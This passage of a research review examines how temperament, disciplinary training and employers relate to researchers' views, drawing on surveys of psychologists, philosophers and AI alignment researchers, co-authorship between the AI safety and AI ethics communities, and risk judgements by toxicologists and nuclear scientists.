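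The coefficient for similar traits was 0.022, about half the coefficient for similar methods (0.046) and close to the one for similar research areas (0.026). The coefficient for similar topics was smaller, at 0.008.

Sulik and colleagues found that psychologists who tolerated ambiguity were less likely to think that biological mechanisms are the key to human behaviour. The coefficient was about −0.10, both before and after adjusting for whether the psychologists worked in cognitive neuroscience or animal behaviour and whether they used brain imaging or surveys.

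The adjustment made so little difference partly because psychologists with similar traits barely clustered in the same parts of the field. Across pairs of psychologists, similarity in traits had a correlation of only 0.01 with similarity in research areas and 0.03 with similarity in methods. Temperament may still sort people in particular cases. For instance, psychologists with strong spatial imagery were more likely to use mathematical models, even after adjustment for their research area, gender and opinion of such models.

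However, the comparison of pairs did not adjust for supervisors' schools of thought, and two people who study memory with the same methods may have had supervisors from rival schools. It also did not adjust for gender, although men and women answered differently on several themes.

### Traces in published work

Many respondents let Sulik and colleagues link their answers to their publications. The team built three maps of psychology articles. The first placed articles close together if their titles and abstracts used similar language, the second if they were close in the citation network, and the third if they shared authors. Each map had 128 dimensions, and a researcher's position was the average position of their articles. The team could then test whether psychologists with similar traits or similar views also published similar work.

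The table gives the coefficients, each adjusted for the other entries in its column.

| Similarity in | Views on the 16 themes | Co-authors | Titles and abstracts | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | 0.026 | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.299 |
| Methods | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Topics | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Traits | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Views on the 16 themes | | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
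| Co-authors | | | 0.090 | 0.240 |

Traits matter about as much as research area for what psychologists believe, but they matter very little for what psychologists cite. For citations, the coefficient for research area is nearly a hundred times larger than the one for traits. Views on the 16 themes are more closely related to citations than traits are, but the relationship is still small. All of these coefficients are statistically significant, but almost any coefficient would be with more than 11 million pairs.

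Sulik and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because comparing pairs mixes related traits and themes with many unrelated ones. They also argue that effects within one field should be small. An earlier study that ranged from physicists to sociologists found correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and broad theoretical commitments, but two psychologists probably have more in common than a physicist and a sociologist.

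Imprecise questionnaires also make the associations look weaker than they are. People's scores on the test of tolerance of ambiguity correlate at only 0.63 with their scores six months later. Correcting for this would raise the largest association from 0.18 to about 0.23, but tolerance of ambiguity would still explain only about 5% of the variance in that view.

A trait can also influence a view by giving a researcher relevant evidence. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether mental images play a part in thinking or are only a by-product of it, and earlier studies found that their positions correlate with how vivid their own mental images are. A scientist with vivid imagery has observed something that a colleague without it has not. This fits White's point that the cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it, although the scientist could still be wrong to assume that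 other people's minds work the same way.

### Personality and the views of philosophers

In 1907 the philosopher and psychologist William James described the history of philosophy as largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". He contrasted "tender-minded" philosophers, who tend to be religious, optimistic and guided by principles, with "tough-minded" ones, who tend to be sceptical, pessimistic and guided by facts. Yaden and Anderson (2021) tested this idea in *The psychology of philosophy* by surveying 314 professional philosophers, most of them professors. The survey covered 30 standard philosophical questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will, which the researchers split into 70 separate views. It also covered the philosophers' personality, wellbeing, experiences and habits.

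Yaden and Anderson measured personality using the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). They predicted that agreeable and conscientious philosophers would lean towards tender-minded views, such as belief in God and in a non-physical mind, but neither trait correlated with the overall measure of such views.

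In a wider search, they compared every trait with all 70 views. With so many comparisons, some correlations will look impressive by luck, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real relationship. After the correction, none of the Big Five traits correlated significantly with any view.

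Some other traits were associated with philosophers' views. Philosophers who took more interest in numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes (0.22), and physicalists, who think the mind is physical (0.20). Their confidence in their own ability with numbers had no detectable association with either view. Philosophers who denied free will were less satisfied with their lives (−0.24) and reported more anxiety and depression (0.21).

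Yaden and Anderson concluded that James overstated his case, but their result does not contradict that of Sulik and colleagues. Yaden and Anderson had 314 participants and corrected for 70 comparisons, so a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. Even the largest association Sulik and colleagues found among psychologists would have fallen below that threshold. Yaden and Anderson also measured each Big Five trait with only two questions, which makes weak associations harder to detect.

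The correction was also less strict than it sounds, because Yaden and Anderson applied it to one trait at a time. They measured around 39 traits and background characteristics, so they should expect about two false positives in total. The direction of causation is also unclear. Unhappiness might make it harder to believe in free will, or believing that nobody has free will might make people unhappy. An interest in numbers could lead someone to consequentialism, but consequentialists also have more reason to be interested in numbers.

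Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, shows how other factors can account for such correlations. He measured reflectiveness with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among philosophers and members of the public, scores correlated with a range of philosophical views, but most of the correlations became undetectable once he adjusted for factors such as philosophical training, mathematical ability, personality, age and gender. A few remained, including one between unreflective thinking and belief in God.

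### The personalities of alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on AI safety is a survey by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through posts on the online forum LessWrong. The company promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response.

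Respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. Respondents valued compassion highly and tradition little. Their scores for liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control, formed a bell curve. About 55% called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, and only four conservative.

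The result for neuroticism is doubtful. Sleegers and Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities pointed out in *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community* (2024) that AE Studio's "general population" appears to have been a sample of Brazilians. Their own data came from about 1,600 effective altruists surveyed in 2018, a group that overlaps with alignment researchers. The men in that group scored lower on neuroticism than other men of the same age.

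Temperament can explain disagreements among alignment researchers only if it varies with their opinions. Even a solid difference between researchers and the public would show only that researchers are unusual. Berg and colleagues used a random forest to test whether traits predict opinions. This method combines the predictions of many decision trees built from random parts of the data. Using only people's trait scores, it predicted their positions on several alignment questions better than chance.

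Berg reported that how much a person valued liberty was the most useful trait for predicting support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which more than 60% of respondents favoured. A link is plausible because a pause would probably require governments to restrict what companies do. But the ranking does not show whether people who prize liberty are for or against a pause, and some trait has to come top even if none of them predicts much. For views on the promise of research on controlling AI, the top trait was self-control. An explanation would be easy to invent whichever trait came top, including the idea that disciplined people want disciplined machines.

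Women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject like computer science or mathematics. But men outnumbered women by about nine to one, so these results may rest on only about a dozen women. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between averages is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, too wide to establish a slight difference. Men and women may also have come from different disciplines, which could explain both these results and the gender differences in research interests among applicants to one safety fellowship.

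About 22 people, or 18% of the sample, led or helped to lead alignment organisations. Some of them were extremely optimistic by temperament. The questions were about general optimism, such as whether people see the glass as half full, rather than about AI. Berg and colleagues infer that good leaders need to believe their efforts will pay off. But optimists may also be more willing to start organisations, and leaders may describe themselves as optimistic because their staff and donors expect it. An optimistic temperament also does not imply a low risk estimate, because a person can think a catastrophe is likely and still expect hard work to make a difference.

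### A correlation of 0.19 and how many like it chance would produce

One result directly links a preferred agenda to how steeply people discount the future. AE Studio measured this trait by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with a number called k, which is higher for less patient people. An amount A after a delay D is worth A ÷ (1 + kD) today, so for someone with a k of 0.01 per day, $100 in a hundred days is worth $50 now.

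Respondents with a higher k tended to see more promise in theoretical work on alignment (correlation 0.19, p = 0.03). Berg and colleagues suggest that people who discount the future more may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be more willing to support work with no immediate use. The result gives little support to this explanation, because the opposite result would have been at least as easy to explain. Theory takes a long time to produce results, so patient people should like it more.

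The correlation of 0.19 is also small, since it means that differences in discounting explain under 4% of the variance in support for theory. With 125 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.35. More than 70% of them had extremely low discount rates, so the result depends heavily on the minority who did not.

The number of possible comparisons is a bigger problem. The survey measured at least 13 traits: the Big Five, three moral values, risk-taking, discounting, self-control, communal orientation and optimism. It also covered at least 15 opinions about alignment: four on how promising broad types of research are, and 11 on statements such as that the field is on track or that AGI will arrive within five years. That makes at least 13 × 15 = 195 pairs of a trait and an opinion.

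If no trait were related to any opinion, about ten of the 195 correlations (5%) would still have a p-value below 0.05, and about six would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The correlation between discounting and support for theory could easily be one of those six. Even if only the 13 traits' correlations with support for theory had been tested, there would be about a one in three chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck, assuming the traits were independent of one another.

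A Bonferroni correction for 195 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.00026. In a sample of 125, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to meet that threshold, well above 0.19. This harsh standard would hide many real effects. A fairer test would be to count how many of the 195 correlations have a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about ten. Finding 40 would be good evidence that temperament matters somewhere, even if nobody could say which of the 40 were real. AE Studio has published the anonymised data, so anyone can do the count.

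The random forest may be better evidence than any single correlation because it uses all the traits at once. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model was tested on people outside its training data, since a flexible model can fit noise in the data used to train it.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach statistical significance. With 125 people, a correlation must be at least 0.18 to have a p-value below 0.05. If the true correlation between a trait and an opinion were 0.05, a survey of this size would usually miss it, and any that detected it would report a correlation more than three times the true value.

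Berg and colleagues described their project as exploratory and asked others to replicate its main results with more focused studies, but nobody appears to have done so. In the closest comparison, Sleegers and Moss tested whether personality predicted which causes effective altruists prioritized, and found only small associations. People who were less inclined to see things from others' point of view gave somewhat more priority to long-term causes, which included AI risk. None of the Big Five traits was significantly associated with these priorities after adjustment for age and sex.

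### Who answered AE Studio's survey

One reader of the results, who had quit the survey partway through, suspected that it had attracted junior people less involved in the field. The reader argued that busy senior researchers would be unlikely to spend time on a questionnaire from a company they might not have heard of, and that the "leaders" who replied might run small or informal organisations.

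AE Studio's team replied that about 80% of respondents received funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents worked at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The survey took around 15 minutes, so the $40 donation worked out to about $160 an hour.

The reply shows that most respondents were alignment researchers, but not that they were senior. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. An organisation appears on the list even if only one employee took part.

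Kai Williams, a survey respondent, gave a more specific reason for concern. People had promoted the survey on the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt at the time. Williams wanted the programme to get the $40 donation and was unsure whether someone with so little experience counted as an "alignment researcher". AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other choice.

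Williams also checked whether experience affected the answers. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Personality scores were similar in both groups. The junior sample therefore probably affects the survey's percentages more than its average personality scores. It could still affect correlations between traits and opinions, if newcomers rely more on temperament and experienced researchers more on what they have learned.

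### Whether temperament causes the views

Sulik and colleagues' study of psychologists and AE Studio's survey both recorded traits and opinions at the same time, so neither shows whether temperament shapes people's views or the reverse. Questionnaires also measure how people describe themselves, which their work may affect. A psychologist who has come to believe that behaviour depends on context may start to notice their own inconsistencies. An alignment researcher who thinks about catastrophes all day may become more anxious.

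In *Philosophical Temperament*, Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) studied more than 4,000 people and found that philosophers were more reflective than others with the same level of education. They could not tell whether philosophy teaches people to reflect or attracts those who already do, and they recommended a study that follows people over time.

A study like that in AI safety would measure students' traits before they entered the field and their preferred agendas several years later. It would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and most of the associations among psychologists were weaker than that. It should also include students who never go into AI safety. If almost everyone who joins the field is high in openness, for example, openness could strongly affect who joins and still explain none of the disagreements among those who do.

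Suppose such a study found that temperament affects views on AI safety, and that the link is as strong as the largest one found among the psychologists. If Joel knew whether Mara was more or less tolerant of ambiguity than the typical researcher, he could use this to guess which side of the typical view she takes on a disputed question. He would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

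## How disciplinary training divides research on AI safety and AI ethics

Mara and Joel differ in training as well as temperament, and they work in different research communities. The AI safety community has historically focused on controlling advanced systems, and the AI ethics community on present harms and fairness. Some researchers belong to both, and estimates of how separate the communities are depend heavily on how the overlap is counted.

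### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in the ethics, fairness or security of AI.

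The search for relevant papers used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". At least one keyword appeared in 11,831 papers. Many of these were about other topics, so a language model screened their titles and abstracts and kept only those mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

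Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed otherwise. They scored each author the same way, pooling all of that author's papers. The network includes only authors with at least two papers.

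| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

Two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% in this network.

Roytburg and Miller compared this with two null models, versions of the network with any real preference removed. In one, they kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either.

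### What the 83.1% figure means

If two groups are about the same size, homophily will be about 50% even when everyone picks co-authors at random. Of the 2,236 pure authors, 55.1% are in safety and 44.9% in ethics, so random pairing would give 0.551² + 0.449², or 50.5%. Links between the groups would then make up the other 49.5%, but in the real network they make up only 16.9%, about a third of that share.

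It is less clear which authors the 83.1% covers. Roytburg and Miller write that these collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be true of everyone they counted. An author who had written only pure safety papers could not have written one with an author who had written only pure ethics papers, because it would have had to be both. A network made up only of such authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%. The links between the groups must involve authors with mixed work whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, presumably according to which keywords were more common in their papers, though they do not explain how.

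Their other figures support the same conclusion. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2% were with another ethics author. For every link between the groups, there were therefore about 2.77 links within safety (73.5 ÷ 26.5) and 2.14 within ethics (68.2 ÷ 31.8). Links within a group thus made up 4.91 of every 5.91 links, a homophily of 83.1%, which matches the published figure without including a third group of mixed authors.

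Someone whose keywords are 60% safety and 40% ethics probably counts as a safety author, so a paper by two such people would count as evidence of insularity. The figure shows that people who lean the same way tend to write together, but it doesn't show that four in five collaborations are between specialists.

About half of the authors in the network (51%) are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both communities, which makes the communities look less separate. Authors do still specialise. If each had written exactly two papers, picked at random from the 6,442, about 59% would be mixed, and the expected figure is higher because many have written more than two. Some authors may be mixed only in a trivial sense, because a single keyword is enough. For example, a paper about how a model reaches its decisions could easily use both "interpretability", which is on the safety list, and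 "transparency", which is on the ethics list.

The method also raises homophily automatically, because the papers that link two authors also help to determine their labels. Suppose every author writes two papers and tosses a coin to decide whether each is about safety or ethics. If two co-authors share one of their papers, and another coin toss settles ties, each has a 75% chance of ending up on that paper's side. They will be on the same side 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though nobody prefers either subject. Neither null model accounts for this, since both separate the labels from the papers that produced them. Only 16.9% of links are between the groups, less than half the 37.5% expected from this baseline, so the divide is real but smaller than a comparison with 50% suggests.

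### How much depends on a few bridging authors

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration is therefore not specific to safety and ethics, since a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together.

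Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the figure of 58.0% to zero, but it did the same in both null models. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is better evidence of dependence on a few people. Prolific authors seem to supply a disproportionate share of the links between the groups.

The distances between authors fit less well with the idea of two isolated communities. About 17% of safety-ethics pairs could be connected in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the share was only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, against 23.6% within safety. So a typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This looks like a fairly dense safety network with a looser ethics network attached to it.

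All of these results leave out preprints, which Roytburg and Miller excluded because they have not passed peer review and might be counted twice if they were later published. But much safety research appears only as preprints, company reports or blog posts, so their network misses many people at AI companies and non-profits. If those people co-author mostly with one another, including them would raise homophily.

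Co-authorship data also doesn't directly measure training, because neither keywords nor links record what anyone studied. The ethics community includes many computer scientists. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites a four-year analysis of the AI ethics conference FAccT, which found that quantitative work on fairness was crowding out discussion of policy and governance. It also notes that machine-learning researchers and AI ethics scholars understand the word "fairness" differently. A computer scientist who writes equations for fairness may share more training with Mara than with Joel.

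### How often the communities discuss each other

Researchers can read and respond to work by people they never co-author with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers. The ethics papers came from the conferences FAccT and AIES. For the safety papers, they added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to a peer-reviewed collection, which let them cover some of the work missing from the co-authorship network.

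They distinguish four ways in which researchers can relate to the other community. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit it. In disengagement, they do not address its ideas. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but work separately. In critical bridging, they look for shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and these scores determined the paper's category.

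| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't show whether disengagement was deliberate. A paper that proposes a faster way to detect bias in a dataset counts as disengaged if it never mentions AI safety, even though AI safety may be irrelevant to its topic. Papers that cite the other field only in passing also count. Without a comparison, such as how often interpretability papers discuss AI control, it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

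Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that talk of future catastrophe obscures harm AI is already causing. Safety papers were about twice as likely to mention ethical concerns alongside their own without examining them. These differences rest on few papers, though, as only 32 of the 3,555 were confrontational.

Ethics and safety researchers also ask different questions about the same problems. Both study how to explain a model's behaviour, but ethics researchers tend to ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can use, while safety researchers tend to ask what the parts of the network compute, so that they can monitor or control it. Both worry that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, may not measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers are more concerned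 with whether benchmarks reveal unfair outcomes, and safety researchers with whether they reveal dangerous abilities.

Papers that engage closely with the other field are mostly about values, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow, rather than engineering methods. None of the 91 papers that bridged the two fields or confronted the other one dealt with making models robust to attack, a topic in about 20% of the disengaged papers.

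Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension between AI safety and AI ethics comes more from the different disciplines the two fields draw on than from disagreement about values. They leave the question to anthropologists because it can't be answered from published papers.

### Training and taste in methods

The survey in *Studying People to Study AI* comes closer to answering this question because it compares researchers by discipline instead of by community. Jessica Bo and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents described their main area as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative (10). Sociotechnical research includes psychology, social science and the study of how people use computers. Normative research is mainly philosophy.

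Respondents considered four possible harms: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, biased decisions by AI in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. For each harm, they rated the usefulness of several research methods from 1 to 5. Some methods involved studying people, such as testing employees' programming skills over several years, while others, such as running an automated benchmark, did not. Bo and colleagues then calculated how much higher each person rated the methods that involved people than the rest.

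For a serious harm that is already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. Technical researchers also preferred studies of people, but by about 0.42 points, or 0.32 points less. Moving a harm into the future reduced the preference by a similar amount, 0.33 points. For extinction, the model therefore predicts that technical researchers see almost no difference between the two kinds of method (0.09 points).

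In the survey, technical researchers valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers did. Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue these studies, but the survey doesn't show which group is right, and sociotechnical researchers might overrate the methods they know best. The size of the difference is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.58 points.

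Technical researchers also said they collaborated across disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Yet ratings of the level of risk, which the survey defined as a harm's likelihood multiplied by its severity, did not differ significantly between disciplines. The one clear disagreement was that governance researchers thought the harms were more likely to have begun already.

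Earlier surveys, by contrast, found wide gaps between some groups' risk estimates. One reason for the difference may be that Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people interested in both safety and ethics. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area. Still, the result shows that people can broadly agree on how serious a set of risks is and disagree about how to study them.

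The interviews suggest how training could produce such differences. One student doing sociotechnical research in Europe had mentors who opposed research on human subjects. Another, in North America, had a supervisor who cared about improving benchmark scores and reaching AGI. This student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they thought important while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. A student in a theoretical group avoided studying people partly because such work carried little prestige there. She also feared that colleagues would see it as "woman" research and take her less seriously as a theorist.

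These students had not adopted their supervisors' views about what was worthwhile, but their training limited what they could do, or do openly. Students whose supervisors had persuaded them would be less likely to describe their training as a constraint, and less likely to volunteer for an interview about research on people. The interviews are therefore good evidence of pressure, but they can't show how often that pressure changes anyone's mind.

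Lack of familiarity may matter more than career pressure. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to study people at 1.9 on average as an obstacle to doing so, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. One technical student thought qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Shortages of time and money were bigger obstacles overall. One interviewee had dropped a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. But all the disciplines reported similar shortages, so cost doesn't explain why technical researchers rate studies of people lower. Worries about careers and publication averaged only about 1, which suggests that losing prestige is a serious concern for a few people and a minor one for most.

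### What fellowship applicants choose

Students who apply for a first position in AI safety have often just left another field, so their choices could show whether they keep its habits. Staff at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interpretability was the most male-dominated interest, and governance the most female-dominated.

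MATS suggested that prior field might explain why men and women choose different research agendas. Men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. On this account, physicists and programmers choose interpretability, and humanities graduates choose governance, because the work resembles what they already do.

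However, the comparison sorted applicants by gender, not by field. Men and women with the same degree might still have different interests, perhaps because they know different people or expect to be received differently. MATS asks applicants about their background, so it could test the explanation by comparing the interests of men and women with the same degree.

Mentors may also sort applicants into agendas by their training. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 intake, interpretability mentors strongly favoured applicants with high mathematics scores. An applicant one standard deviation above average in mathematics had about three times the odds of getting onto a mentor's ranked list, other scores being equal. Mathematics scores made little difference to mentors working on AI control or dangerous-capability evaluations.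 These figures are uncertain because interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people, and the page's written summary contradicts its table about the control mentors.

If the pattern holds, interpretability would fill up with mathematically trained people even if applicants had no preference among research areas. Many applicants do seem flexible at the start. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows the 2,203 people who applied in 2026 chose an average of about 1.6 of the five research tracks. For its theory track, MATS says an applicant's background matters less than a proven ability to do "hard formal work". But people mostly acquire that ability by studying subjects such as mathematics or theoretical physics, so selecting for it still favors applicants with that training.

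### Justified specialisation or inherited habit

The divide can be seen as a sensible division of labour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) encourages mathematicians to choose a problem "whose language already feels like home". This is reasonable advice, since a mathematician can probably contribute more by proving theorems about AI than by learning to run interviews. Joel's knowledge of sociology would similarly be wasted on reverse-engineering neural networks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more cooperation on shared problems, but they also see a case for keeping the communities distinct, because independent lines of research can pursue ideas that a forced merger would dilute.

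Another reading is that researchers inherit their methods and rarely examine them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. A newcomer could easily learn which methods the community respects before learning whether they work.

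The co-authorship network fits both of these readings, because each predicts that people will mostly write with colleagues who do similar work. The readings imply different attitudes to methods from outside a researcher's field. A specialist can value interviews and leave them to someone else, whereas a person following habit is more likely to dismiss them without knowing much about them.

The survey by Bo and colleagues gives some support to both specialisation and habit as explanations. Researchers in every discipline thought studies of people would be more useful in their work than their current practice suggests, and technical researchers preferred such studies for serious present harms, as specialists would. But technical researchers were less sure how to carry out these studies, and people who don't know how a method works are poorly placed to judge its weaknesses. Habit probably explains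 more of the disagreement about what counts as good evidence than of the division of labour.

Specialisation can do harm even when it is justified, because a fix for one community's problem may worsen the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models produce less toxic text can bias them against marginalised groups, which a team that tested only for toxicity would miss.

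An experiment could help show whether researchers doubt the other discipline's evidence because they are unfamiliar with its methods. A fellowship could teach interview methods to a random half of its technical researchers and benchmark design to a random half of its sociotechnical researchers, then ask everyone to rate both kinds of evidence a year later. If the courses brought the two disciplines' ratings closer together, unfamiliarity was part of the problem. If researchers understood the new methods but still rated the evidence as low as before, their doubts would deserve more weight.

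## How employers and sponsors relate to findings in other contested sciences

Too few researchers at AI companies have answered surveys to show whether their employers affect their risk estimates. Toxicologists and nuclear scientists have answered similar questions about their own fields. Investigators have also checked research on smoking, medicines and social media for sponsorship bias, a tendency for funded research to favor the funder in its results or choice of topics.

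### Toxicologists and animal tests

Toxicologists often have to judge whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats would also cause cancer in people. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology whether they agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure the chemical will cause cancer in humans". Only 22% of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with about half of those in universities and government.

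Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in two later surveys. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports 150 replies from the 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports 312 from the 857 members of the British one. Both surveys also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table gives the percentages who agreed.

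| Statement | Country | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | US | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| | Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| | Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Animals' reactions predict humans' | Canada | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| | Britain | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

The gap between industry and universities on the first statement was 27 percentage points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and either of the two smaller gaps could be due to chance. But industry came lowest in all three countries, which would happen only about once in 27 times if employers made no difference.

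Industry toxicologists seem to have doubted animal tests mainly when the results were bad for a chemical. In Canada, their agreement fell by 26 points when the test was said to have found cancer, about twice the fall in the other two groups. But there is a respectable scientific reason for such doubt, because animals in these tests receive very high doses. Of all the British respondents, 85.5% agreed that some studies overestimate the risk to humans because they produce effects that occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of product testing than academics, so they may have known more about its flaws.

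The groups differed in other ways too. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of university respondents and 22.9% of industry respondents, and they were more likely than men to agree that animal cancers imply human ones. This can't explain much of the gap, because even if women were 20 points more likely to agree, their larger share among university respondents would account for only three of the ten points.

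Selection is a better candidate explanation than loyalty to an employer. British academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, workplace chemicals, alcohol and suntanning. Loyalty could explain the difference over medicines and chemicals, but most of these employers had no reason to defend alcohol or suntanning. In the Canadian survey, people who thought one hazard was serious tended to think the others were too, and even ratings of nuclear power and street drugs correlated at 0.32. Some people seem to see more danger everywhere, and they may be less inclined to work for a chemical company.

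### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers by field and employer. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues) describes what appears to be the same survey. It randomly sampled members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. Response rates were 67% and 75%, much higher than in most surveys of AI researchers. The study was also sponsored research, paid for by Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

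Respondents rated four stages of the nuclear process, from producing energy to storing the waste permanently, on a scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". About 25% thought permanent storage posed extreme risk or a lot of risk, while 43% thought it posed slight risk or none.

Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. These differences were statistically significant but could be small, since a large sample can make even small differences significant. With two groups of 500, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be enough.

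Government toxicologists in the US and Canada answered much like academics, while federal scientists in the nuclear survey were closer to the private sector. Many government toxicologists worked for regulators, whereas the federal government ran nuclear facilities. What an employer does may therefore affect its scientists' views more than whether it makes a profit. Selection would produce the same pattern, though, since a physicist who feared nuclear waste would be unlikely to apply to a nuclear laboratory.

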